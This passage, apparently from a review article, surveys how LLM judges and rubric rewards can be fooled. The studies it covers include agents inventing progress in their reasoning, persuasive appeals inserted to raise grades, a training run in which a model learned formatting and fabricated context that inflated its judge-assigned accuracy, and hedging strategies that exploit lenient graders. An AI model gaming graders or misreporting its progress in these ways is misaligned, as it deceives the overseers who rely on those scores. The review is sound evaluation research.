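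The paper defines alignment inconsistently. In the methods section, it means whether the proposal addresses the stated problem, but in the results it means how close the proposal is to the method that actually worked. Under either definition, most of the newer model's gain in score came from detail and originality, and its yes-or-no forecasts were no better than the older model's.

### Rubrics that contain the solution

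Correlations are much higher in mathematics. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 solve each training problem several times, compare the solutions that reached the right answer with those that didn't, and write a rubric for each problem. Each rubric lists recommended steps, and some also include pitfalls and bonus items for elegant reasoning. The researchers then sampled 100 solutions at ten points during the training of another model and compared the judge's verdicts with whether the answers were correct.

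| Rubric item | Solutions with right answers | Solutions with wrong answers | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended step carried out | 74.2% | 24.7% | 0.62 |
| Fell into a pitfall | 2.5% | 24.2% | −0.31 |
| Earned a bonus | 12.5% | 0% | 0.28 |

The judge, a 20-billion-parameter open model, agreed with human annotators on 89% of the 664 items, so its verdicts were fairly reliable. But the rubrics are close to answer keys. In one sample problem, *x* + 1/*y* = 3 and *y* + 1/*x* = 4, and the task is to find *xy* + 1/*xy*. The recommended steps are to multiply the two equations to get 12, expand the product to *xy* + 2 + 1/*xy*, and state that *xy* + 1/*xy* = 10, so a solution can satisfy the last step only by giving the right answer.

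The correlation of 0.62 also pools answers from different problems and stages of training. It may well be lower among answers to a single problem, as with the five judges compared earlier on best-of-*n* selection.

### Right answers from wrong steps

When a program can check the final answer, grading the reasoning may look unnecessary. But models often reach right answers by bad reasoning. Xie and colleagues had a language model check every step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B and reported counts for 997 of them:

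| | All steps correct | At least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 194 | 194 |
| Wrong final answer | 18 | 591 |

Half of the right answers came from solutions that contained an error. Rewarding only the final answer would reinforce those errors and penalise the correct half of the steps in failed solutions.

In the same counts, solutions with no wrong step reached the right answer 92% of the time, compared with 25% for those with at least one, a correlation of 0.56. However, the checker could see the correct final answer, which would have made it easier to find fault with solutions that reached a different one.

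*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the faults in solutions that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning, with human checks on the classification. One type, the miracle step, is an abrupt jump to the correct result with no valid derivation before it, which a program that checks only the final answer can't detect. Probing experiments link these jumps to memorisation, as the model appears to recall the answer instead of working it out.

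The paper's remedy is a reward model that scores the whole solution from 0 to 1 against a rubric written for that problem, with lower scores for logical flaws. Training on this reward gave better results on four mathematics benchmarks than training on final answers alone. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the share of problems the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps were 71% less common than in a model trained only on final answers.

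Xie and colleagues also got better results by grading the process, but they kept the reward for a correct final answer. Their method adds rubric credit for individual steps to that reward. It raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six benchmarks to 72.5%, compared with 67.3% for a similar training run that rewarded only the answer. These results are the strongest evidence for rewarding reasoning, and both depend on rubrics specific to each problem.

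### What selection and training do to the correlation

A correlation between rubric scores and accuracy may not hold once only the highest-scoring answers are kept. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.62, the correlation among the top-scoring tenth of answers is 0.31, because those answers have similar scores but still differ in accuracy for other reasons. Under the same assumption, a correlation of 0.19 falls to 0.08. The correlation falls even if no model has learned to exploit the judge.

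Training can do more damage, through causal Goodhart. A model rewarded for mentioning how often similar events have happened can settle on a number first and add the mention afterward. Karvetski and colleagues stress that their findings are correlational. People in the tournament who were randomly assigned to training in probability wrote rationales with more statistical reasoning and more facts. This shows that this instruction can change the markers of good reasoning, but not that the markers make forecasts more accurate.

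Xie and colleagues classed a solution as looping if it repeated steps or paragraphs, or contained more than 20 phrases of self-correction. This visible sign of effort was associated with higher accuracy before training and lower accuracy afterward. On AIME 2025 problems, 25.9% of the untrained model's looping solutions were correct, compared with 16.1% of its other solutions. After training on a single rubric score for the whole response, 24.2% of looping solutions were correct, compared with 53.4% of the others.

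The "looping" label covers different habits in the untrained and trained models. The untrained model averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases per solution, so its loops must have been mostly plain repetition, while the trained model averaged 25.4. Overall accuracy rose during this training, so the rubric reward did some good. But a developer who treated looping as a good sign because of the correlation measured on the untrained model would have been wrong by the end of training.

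How well a criterion keeps predicting correct answers probably depends on what a model must do to satisfy it. A model can write "let me check that again" without checking anything, but to state that *xy* + 1/*xy* = 10 it must have the answer, which it may have remembered rather than derived. Forecasting rubrics have to rely mostly on the first kind of criterion, because nobody can write the outcome into a rubric before the event.

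## What changes a judge's verdict when the answer stays the same

Well-explained answers are often better, so a judge that prefers them may be responding to the answer, the explanation or both. Experimenters can separate the two by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the text around it. In these experiments, a relevant explanation made most judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Several judges also preferred headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. Length preferences varied between judges and tests.

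### One answer, with and without an explanation

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JUPE, a benchmark for judges that read images as well as text. Each item has an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. One question, for example, asks which country on a line chart ended with the second-lowest GDP per person. The judge gets no reference answer and has to check the proposed answer against the image. It chooses "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct". The first two count as rejection and the last two as acceptance.

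The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that can lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen judges then evaluated each answer alone and with several kinds of text. One was the chain of thought that GPT-5.4 mini wrote before answering. Another was a plain justification that the same model wrote afterwards. The third was a set of rewrites of the chain of thought that used 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, expert endorsement and threats.

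There were also two controls. The vacuous text was a paragraph about examining the image carefully, with nothing specific to the question. The mismatched text was a chain of thought from a different question in the same field.

The first two columns of figures below are averages over the 14 judges. The last two are calculated from those averages, using formulas explained below.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Discriminability *d′* | Criterion *c* |
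|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Vacuous text | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Mismatched chain of thought | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | +0.38 |

Adding a chain of thought lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 42.4% to 28.6%. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with the vacuous text.

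Deliberate persuasion worked no better than ordinary explanation. Three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric the texts contained, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with the fall in rejections of wrong answers. Threats lowered these rejections by 15.2 points and packing in information by 14.4.

### Better judgment or a lower bar

The explanations also made judges less likely to reject right answers. The judges may have understood the answers better, or they may just have accepted more answers, right or wrong. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to distinguish between these two possibilities.

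The theory assumes that a judge forms an impression of how correct each answer seems and accepts every answer above some cutoff. Right answers seem more correct on average, but the impressions of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The decision criterion, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. A judge with a *d′* of 0 can't tell right from wrong, and a judge with a negative *c* leans towards acceptance. If a judge rejects a share *R*<sub>wrong</sub> of wrong answers and a share *R*<sub>right</sub> of right ones, then

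$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{right}}) \qquad c = \frac{z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{right}})}{2}$$

Here *z* turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion below it, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The average rates without an explanation give

$$d' = -0.192 - (-0.729) = 0.537 \qquad c = \frac{-0.192 - 0.729}{2} = -0.460$$

and with a chain of thought they give

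$$d' = -0.565 - (-1.190) = 0.625 \qquad c = \frac{-0.565 - 1.190}{2} = -0.878$$

The cutoff therefore moved by 0.42 towards acceptance, while discriminability rose by only 0.09. The results were similar when the researchers calculated the changes for each judge separately and then averaged them. The cutoff moved by 0.45 towards acceptance (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.56). Discriminability rose by 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.31), so it may not have changed at all.

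The harm from a lower cutoff depends on how the score is used. When the score is used to measure a model's accuracy, a lower cutoff adds directly to the error. In JUPE, 47% of the proposed answers were right, but the judges accepted about 67% of them without explanations and 79% with chains of thought. In best-of-*n* selection, a lower cutoff matters less if every candidate has an explanation, because all of them benefit, and more if only some have one. The judges accepted wrong answers with a chain of thought 71.4% of the time, nearly as often as right answers without one (76.7%).

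The share of correct verdicts fell by less than two points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. An evaluator who tracked only that share would hardly notice the change.

### Irrelevant text, resistant judges and warnings

In the controls, the vacuous text made judges slightly stricter. The mismatched text made them reject more than half of the right answers, although the image, question and answer were the same. Judges evidently check whether an explanation fits the answer rather than simply rewarding its presence, but they give this fit too much weight compared with the image.

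Two of the 14 judges did not become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 63.5% with a chain of thought. It became stricter by about the same small amount with every kind of text except the mismatched one, so the text's support for the answer seems to have had no effect. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with a chain of thought (34.4%, up from 28.1%) and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But its discriminability rose by 0.29 even with the vacuous text, so useful information in the explanations can't fully account for the improvement. Luna did become more lenient on a second set of questions, about objects in photographs, where a plain justification lowered its rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%.

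The judges themselves answered only 52% of the questions in the main set correctly. Cai and colleagues also tested 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly, yet persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to about 77%. Being able to answer a question correctly seems to weaken the effect without removing it. All of these judges ran with reasoning switched off or set to the lowest level available, so a developer who allows more reasoning may get better results.

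The effect also grew when the explanation and answer were in a single response, which is how models usually write. On a scale from 0 to 1, six open judges raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23, compared with about 0.14 when the two were in separate fields.

Ten judges rejected an average of 40.2% of wrong answers without explanations, but only 24.4% when the answers came with persuasive explanations. The researchers then tested five one-sentence additions to the judges' instructions. Asking the judges to be conservative raised the rejection rate from 24.4% to 30.4%, and asking them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. The other three additions, including a warning that the explanation might bias them, made almost no difference. The request to be conservative also increased the rejection of right answers from 11.3% to 14.3%, so it mostly made the judges stricter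 overall. Its effect varied widely between judges, nearly doubling Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers but slightly lowering InternVL3.5-8B's.

### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models often write hundreds of words of working before a short answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether judges do better when they can read this working. The judges answered "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

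The small model Qwen3-8B correctly answered only 23.2% of 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The table shows how two judges graded its answers. Tu and colleagues report the judges' errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts them into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

| Judge | Reasoning shown | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts | *d′* | *c* |
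|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 50% | 16% | 58% | 1.02 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 86% | 4% | 33% | 0.65 | −1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | 29% | 9% | 76% | 1.88 | −0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 8% | 44% | 84% | 1.59 | +0.64 |

Qwen3-8B and most of the other weaker judges accepted most wrong answers once they saw the reasoning behind them. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct verdicts rose from 76% to 84%, and Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors.

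The last two columns suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved because it became much stricter, which helps when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. It also rejected 44% of the right answers, and its discriminability fell slightly, though with only 116 right answers the fall could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.1 shows the same pattern on this set. Its correct verdicts rose from 63% to 76%, while its discriminability fell from 1.49 to 1.40.

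A weak judge can seem to improve when it sees the reasoning because it accepts more answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When Qwen3-8B judged those answers, it accepted 74% without the reasoning and 99% with it, which raised its share of correct verdicts from 75% to 95%. On 140 answers to harder problems, half of them right, seeing the reasoning lowered that share from 68% to 58%.

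Strong judges also became more lenient when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions sample correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 12% of its wrong answers without seeing the reasoning and 63% after reading it. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 17% to 87%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks more plausible and better organised. Doubt expressed in the reasoning may also affect the verdict. One of Qwen3-8B's traces gives 1958 as the year Toyota came to the United States but mentions that some sources might give 1957, the right answer. A judge that has to choose between "certain" and "uncertain" could easily react to such a remark.

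In another test, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the beginning and to 39.2% when they came at the end. With the sentences at the beginning, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of answers, although 44.8% were correct. As with the mismatched text in JUPE, the judges rejected correct answers because of the text beside them.

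### Agents that report progress they haven't made

Judges also grade agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The judge typically sees the agent's actions, its reasoning and a screenshot from each step, and decides whether the agent succeeded. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) kept the actions and screenshots fixed and had a language model rewrite the reasoning. The experiment tested nine judges on 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites.

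One task was to find a hot spring package starting on March 30. The agent clicked on March 31, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the attempt a failure. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to include the false claim that it had selected March 30, the judge changed its verdict to success, although the record still included the click on March 31.

Among rewrites that changed only the style, making the reasoning sound more confident and fluent raised the false-positive rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, while making it sound slow and methodical had a smaller effect. Other rewrites added false content by inventing progress, blaming the website or redefining the task. Inventing progress had the largest effect on average. It raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 27 points and reversed 42% of its correct failure verdicts. Judges with stronger visual reasoning, such as o4-mini, were less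 affected. Weak visual perception doesn't fully explain the errors, though, because GPT-4o's rate still rose by 17.5 points when it read text descriptions instead of the screenshots.

Only the style rewrites measure a preference for form. A claim that the right date has been selected is false evidence, and a judge that accepts it has failed to check the record. The difference in size is consistent with JUPE, where supporting the specific answer mattered but adding rhetoric didn't.

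Warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the damage from invented progress, from 27 points to 18 in GPT-4o's case. But the judges that best resisted manipulation also detected the fewest real successes. Removing the reasoning lowered o4-mini's detection of real successes by about 13 points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such fixes mainly make judges stricter and don't help them tell real progress from invented.

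### Sentences that ask for a better score

A writer can also appeal to the judge directly. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences, such as a claim that an expert had checked the work, to mathematics solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen judges scored the solutions on a scale of 0 to 5.

The most effective technique was telling the judge that it had approved of similar reasoning before. This raised Qwen 2.5 72B's average score on one benchmark from 3.48 to 3.59. The largest reported rise was 8%, when GPT-3.5-turbo's average went from 3.88 to 4.19. Appeals to pity raised scores in only 7 of 24 comparisons. Hwang and colleagues also report average increases for each technique, but these averages leave out the cases where the score didn't rise, so they overstate the typical effect.

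These effects are small next to the judges' general leniency. Without any persuasion, Qwen 2.5 72B gave flawed solutions around 3.5 out of 5 on most benchmarks. Some of that score may be fair partial credit, since human reviewers had made sure that each solution followed a coherent line of reasoning.

Arguments sway people too. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people and 17 language models to rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer. On questions about social situations, eight OpenAI models rated the right answer 1.73 points above a wrong one without arguments. When each answer came with an argument in its favour, the gap shrank to 1.11. For people, it shrank from 1.76 to 1.03.

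Part of this is because right answers started near the top of the scale and had less room to rise. But people lowered their ratings of right answers after reading an argument in favour, perhaps because defending something obvious made it seem doubtful. Showing both sides didn't restore the gap either, and it was then just under 1 point for both groups. An argument for a wrong answer may therefore sway a human reviewer as well as an LLM judge.

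### A training run that learned a layout

Changing an answer's layout can change the verdict even when the argument stays the same. The most striking case comes from a blog post by Su (2026), *When the Judge Gets Played*. Su was training four models with four different mixtures of rewards, 16 runs in all, to study how models learn when to decline a question. One of the rewards came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference.

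Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Su trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the HotpotQA reward alone. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted around 5% of Qwen's answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Su used only for testing. Within a few hundred more steps, the acceptance rate rose to about 95% on SimpleQA and from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA.

Su then checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The post doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. Searching for the reference answer can miss correct answers that are worded differently, but the model had scored 8.0% on the same test before training, so there is no sign that it had learned any facts.

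Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times, and it accepted between 32% and 34% each time, so random variation in the judge wasn't the cause. The look of the answers had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section called "Key context", compared with at most 13%. Su describes these sections as fabricated, so the model had learned to invent supporting material as well as to format it.

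Su had GPT-4o add headings, bullets and structure to answers from several models without changing their content, then graded the answers again to isolate the effect of layout. A second test used GPT-5 to rewrite the answers. The table shows the results on SimpleQA.

| Qwen3-4B | Contains the reference | Accepted as written | Accepted after GPT-4o's rewrite | Accepted after GPT-5's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
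| Before this training | 8.0% | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on mixed rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA alone | 6.7% | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

Across both question sets, GPT-4o's rewriting added 7 to 13 points to the scores of versions that hadn't learned the trick, and GPT-5's added 12 to 17. The version that had learned it lost points in three of four tests and gained 10 in the fourth. The losses would be expected if its layout already suited the judge.

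Su asked the rewriting models not to change the content but doesn't report how many rewritten answers contained the reference answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5 know far more facts than Qwen3-4B and may have corrected some errors. The larger gains from GPT-5 could therefore come from changes in form or from corrected errors.

After this, Su replaced the judge's long instructions, which included worked examples and rules for special cases, with a five-line prompt asking only whether the prediction and the reference meant the same thing. The problem didn't return in any of the many later runs. But it had appeared in only one of the first 16, and Su also removed the randomness from the judge's sampling, so it isn't clear how much the shorter prompt helped. The case shows that a model can learn to exploit such a weakness during training even when the judge is given the right answer, but a single run can't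 show how often this happens.

### Current measurements of layout and length

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured layout preferences more directly. Five judges compared plain-prose answers with versions in Markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. Both versions had the same content, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. Soumik also gave the judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, on average 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In both tests, the bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other.

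*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the effect of length differently, using answers that models had written to ordinary requests. It correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict for 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's.

| Judge | Bias towards formatting (Soumik) | Bias towards length (Soumik) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) |
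|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.003 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred formatted answers. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish how much formatting helps readers, but the difference is large. The judges' preference would matter most when two models write equally good answers but format them differently.

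GPT-4o was the exception, with almost no preference for formatting, yet layout seemed to mislead it in Su's training run. The difference in tasks may be the reason. Soumik's judges compared two versions of the same answer side by side, which makes a difference in layout alone easy to detect. Su's judge graded one answer at a time, and most of the answers were wrong. The contrast also makes it more likely that Su's rewritten answers gained partly because their content had changed.

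The results on length disagree even more. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for padding in Soumik's test but a correlation with length close to zero in Norman and colleagues' test. None of the 21 judges in the latter had a correlation above 0.011, which Norman and colleagues contrast with much larger effects in work from 2023, but they tested only one set of instructions for comparing pairs. In ordinary answers, extra length sometimes adds useful detail and sometimes only padding, so a judge that rewards one and penalises the other could show no overall correlation. Soumik's test isolates padding, but one model wrote all the padded answers, and with 50 pairs the small negative scores for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o could be chance. All five of Soumik's judges could recognise useful length, preferring complete answers to versions cut to about 40% of their length at least 88% of the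 time.

Length can also work against a correct answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using solutions that a model had rewritten to be two or three times as long. Four of the five picked the right solution more often when it was concise. One of these, based on Llama, had an accuracy of 81% when the right solution was concise and 56% when it was verbose, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the fifth, based on an older kind of network called DeBERTa, accuracy was 50% when the right solution was concise and 84% when it was verbose. Penalising long answers would help with that model but make the other four worse.

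## When judges reward hedging and when they punish it

As with length, no single correction for hedging would suit every judge. Some judges mark an answer down for containing "I'm not sure", some rubrics reward expressions of doubt, and some graders give a model credit for naming two answers if either is right. Whether hedging raises or lowers a score depends on the kind of hedging, whether the judge scores one answer or compares two, and the criteria.

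### Four kinds of hedging

Researchers use "hedging" to mean at least four things. The examples below answer the question of how much of a 500 mg dose remains after 18 hours. The correct answer is 62.5 mg.

| Kind | Example | What happens to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty words | "It's probably 62.5 mg." | Same figure, held less firmly |
| Disclaimer | "62.5 mg. Always consult a pharmacist." | Unchanged |
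| Several conclusions | "62.5 mg or 125 mg, depending on how you count." | Covers a right and a wrong figure |
| Declining to answer | "I can't determine this." | None given |

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) separates the strength of a claim (how firmly it is stated) from its scope (how much it covers). Some earlier work puts both on a single scale, since "probably 62.5 mg" and "between 50 and 130 mg" are both harder to refute than "62.5 mg". But a judge may notice a widened range and miss a deleted "probably", and a single scale can't record that difference.

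Graders' instructions often group these kinds together. A judge prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts caveats, opposing arguments and statements of uncertainty as hedging, and treats only refusal separately. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had three judges label refusals and disclaimers separately in translations and summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the judges was about 0.98 for refusals and 0.75 to 0.80 for disclaimers. Counts of disclaimers are therefore less certain than counts of refusals.

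### Uncertainty words cost points

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether confident or doubtful wording changes a judge's verdict. Its first part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, which people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a confident phrase ("I am confident that") and once with a doubtful one ("I'm not sure, but"), and human annotators checked the results. Five judges then compared every version with a reference answer. The table covers the 1,000 answers that GPT-4 wrote. Its last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the change in the decision criterion *c*, where a positive number means the judge became stricter.

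| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, doubtful | Wrong answers accepted, plain | Wrong answers accepted, doubtful | Change in *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% | +1.46 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% | +0.55 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% | +0.24 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% | +0.20 |
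| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% | −0.14 |

Doubtful wording made four of the five judges reject more answers, both correct and incorrect, whereas a plausible explanation made them accept more. The fifth judge, GPT-4-turbo, became slightly more lenient when the wording was doubtful. Confident phrases also made most judges slightly less likely to accept an answer, so these judges accepted plain statements most often.

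Some of the penalty may come from phrases that sound like refusals to answer. One rewritten answer opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names a television character. That could be hard to classify for a judge that has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect". But nine human annotators, three for each version of 100 answers, were about as accurate on answers that expressed doubt (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%).

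The second part of EMBER has 823 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When only the right answer contained a phrase expressing doubt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's fell from 93.3% to 88.3%. GPT-4-turbo's fell from 92.9% to 86.3%, although it had not penalised doubt in single answers, so whether a judge penalises doubt can depend on whether it sees answers singly or in pairs.

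Penalising doubt makes more sense in a pairwise comparison. A judge with no reference answer may not be able to determine which of two answers is right, so doubt expressed in an answer is a fair clue. In EMBER, doubt didn't indicate which answer was right, because the researchers added doubtful phrases to right and wrong answers alike, but a judge could not detect that. Penalising doubt still distorts rankings. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons with the weaker one. After the researchers added doubtful phrases to the stronger model's answers, it won 22.8%.

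All five judges are older models, and current ones may behave differently. In EMBER, the more capable judges were generally less affected, although GPT-4o's verdicts on single answers were the main exception. Even a small penalty for hedging matters when several candidates reach the same conclusion, because pairwise comparison can favour the one that expresses no doubt, whether or not the evidence supports its confidence.

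### Refusals and disclaimers

Judges also mark down refusals, but they are more lenient than users only when the refusal cites ethical reasons. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) used 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A classifier sorted the answers into normal answers, refusals, and disclaimers with at least a partial answer, and separated ethical reasons ("this may be harmful") from technical ones ("I lack real-time data"). Two LLM judges then compared the same pairs.

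The table gives the estimated change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points relative to a normal answer. The estimates adjust for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of opposing answer.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Technical refusal | −20 | −20 | −29 |
| Ethical disclaimer | −6 | −5 | −11 |
| Technical disclaimer | −9 | −6 | −12 |

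Without these adjustments, ethical refusals won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama 3 70B. Pasch calls the difference a moderation bias and suggests that the judges' own safety training causes it. But normal answers won 46% of the time with GPT-4o and 50% with Llama, so a model trained on the judges' verdicts would still learn to answer most questions. The data also can't show whether the users or the judges were right about a given refusal, since people who make a harmful request are unlikely to vote for the model that refused it.

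The balance may differ when the judge assesses only safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests whether adding an apology changes a safety judge's verdict, because models usually apologise when they refuse unsafe requests. The judge could then rate an answer as safer just because it contains an apology.

### Rubrics and graders that pay for hedging

Few studies directly measure how much judges reward hedging. Most of the evidence comes from the wording of rubrics and grading prompts, which shows what judges are told to reward but not how often they reward empty caution.

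Medical rubrics are the clearest case of judges rewarding hedging. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, has a theme called "Responding under uncertainty", which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes as testing whether a model expresses doubt when a case is ambiguous or the evidence is weak. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which trains a medical model on rubrics, gives an example in which a user wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The rubric deducts 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants. It awards 8 points for explaining that the tea may support mood but isn't a sufficient treatment, and 7 for discussing the trials while preserving uncertainty. The untrained model made the false claim and earned neither award, which put it 25 points behind the trained model on those three items.

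The saffron items reward doubt that the evidence supports, and they are specific enough that a stock line about consulting a doctor would satisfy neither. General items for caveats or balance are easier to satisfy with boilerplate, and their weight in a rubric affects what a policy learns.

A rubric can also encourage evasion by penalising it too lightly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them using an ordinary weighted sum. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming one more concrete item, with no analysis, raised the score by 7.3 points. An answer that dropped its main recommendation but mentioned an extra test would therefore score higher than the original. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a similar imbalance, in which the rubric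 rewards coverage more directly than it penalises loss of relevance.

Graders of factual questions differ in how they treat an answer that names several candidates. The prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tells the judge to mark an answer correct if any part of it matches the reference, unless the answer directly contradicts the reference. Suppose a model gives 62.5 mg a 60% chance of being right and 125 mg a 30% chance. If the judge applies the any-part rule literally, naming only 62.5 mg scores 0.6 on average and naming both scores 0.9. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) prevents this by having the judge mark an answer incorrect if it offers several possibilities without choosing one. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses separate prompts for questions with one right answer and questions with several, since naming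 two candidates is evasive for the first type but can be correct for the second.

The any-part rule was meant to handle long-winded answers. One researcher agreed with the judge on 90% of 235 responses, and another agreed on 86%. But these rates are for ordinary answers, and they don't measure what would happen if a policy learned to list candidates.

### The hedging threshold

A short calculation shows when hedging pays. Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of being right if it commits to an answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and hedging earns a fixed amount *h*. Committing earns *p* on average, so a model that maximises its score hedges whenever *p* < *h*. If a wrong answer also costs *λ*, committing earns *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*), and it pays only when

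$$p > \frac{h + \lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading gives nothing for "I don't know", so the confidence threshold for answering is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) for errors, which sets the threshold at *t*. Other schemes give credit for abstaining. *VB* (2026), a benchmark on what is visible in images, gives 0.25 points for it, and one prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 0.4 points and deducts one point for errors.

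| Scheme | Right | Wrong | Declining | Commit when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *VB* | up to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *I-CALM* | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, *t* = 0.75 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |

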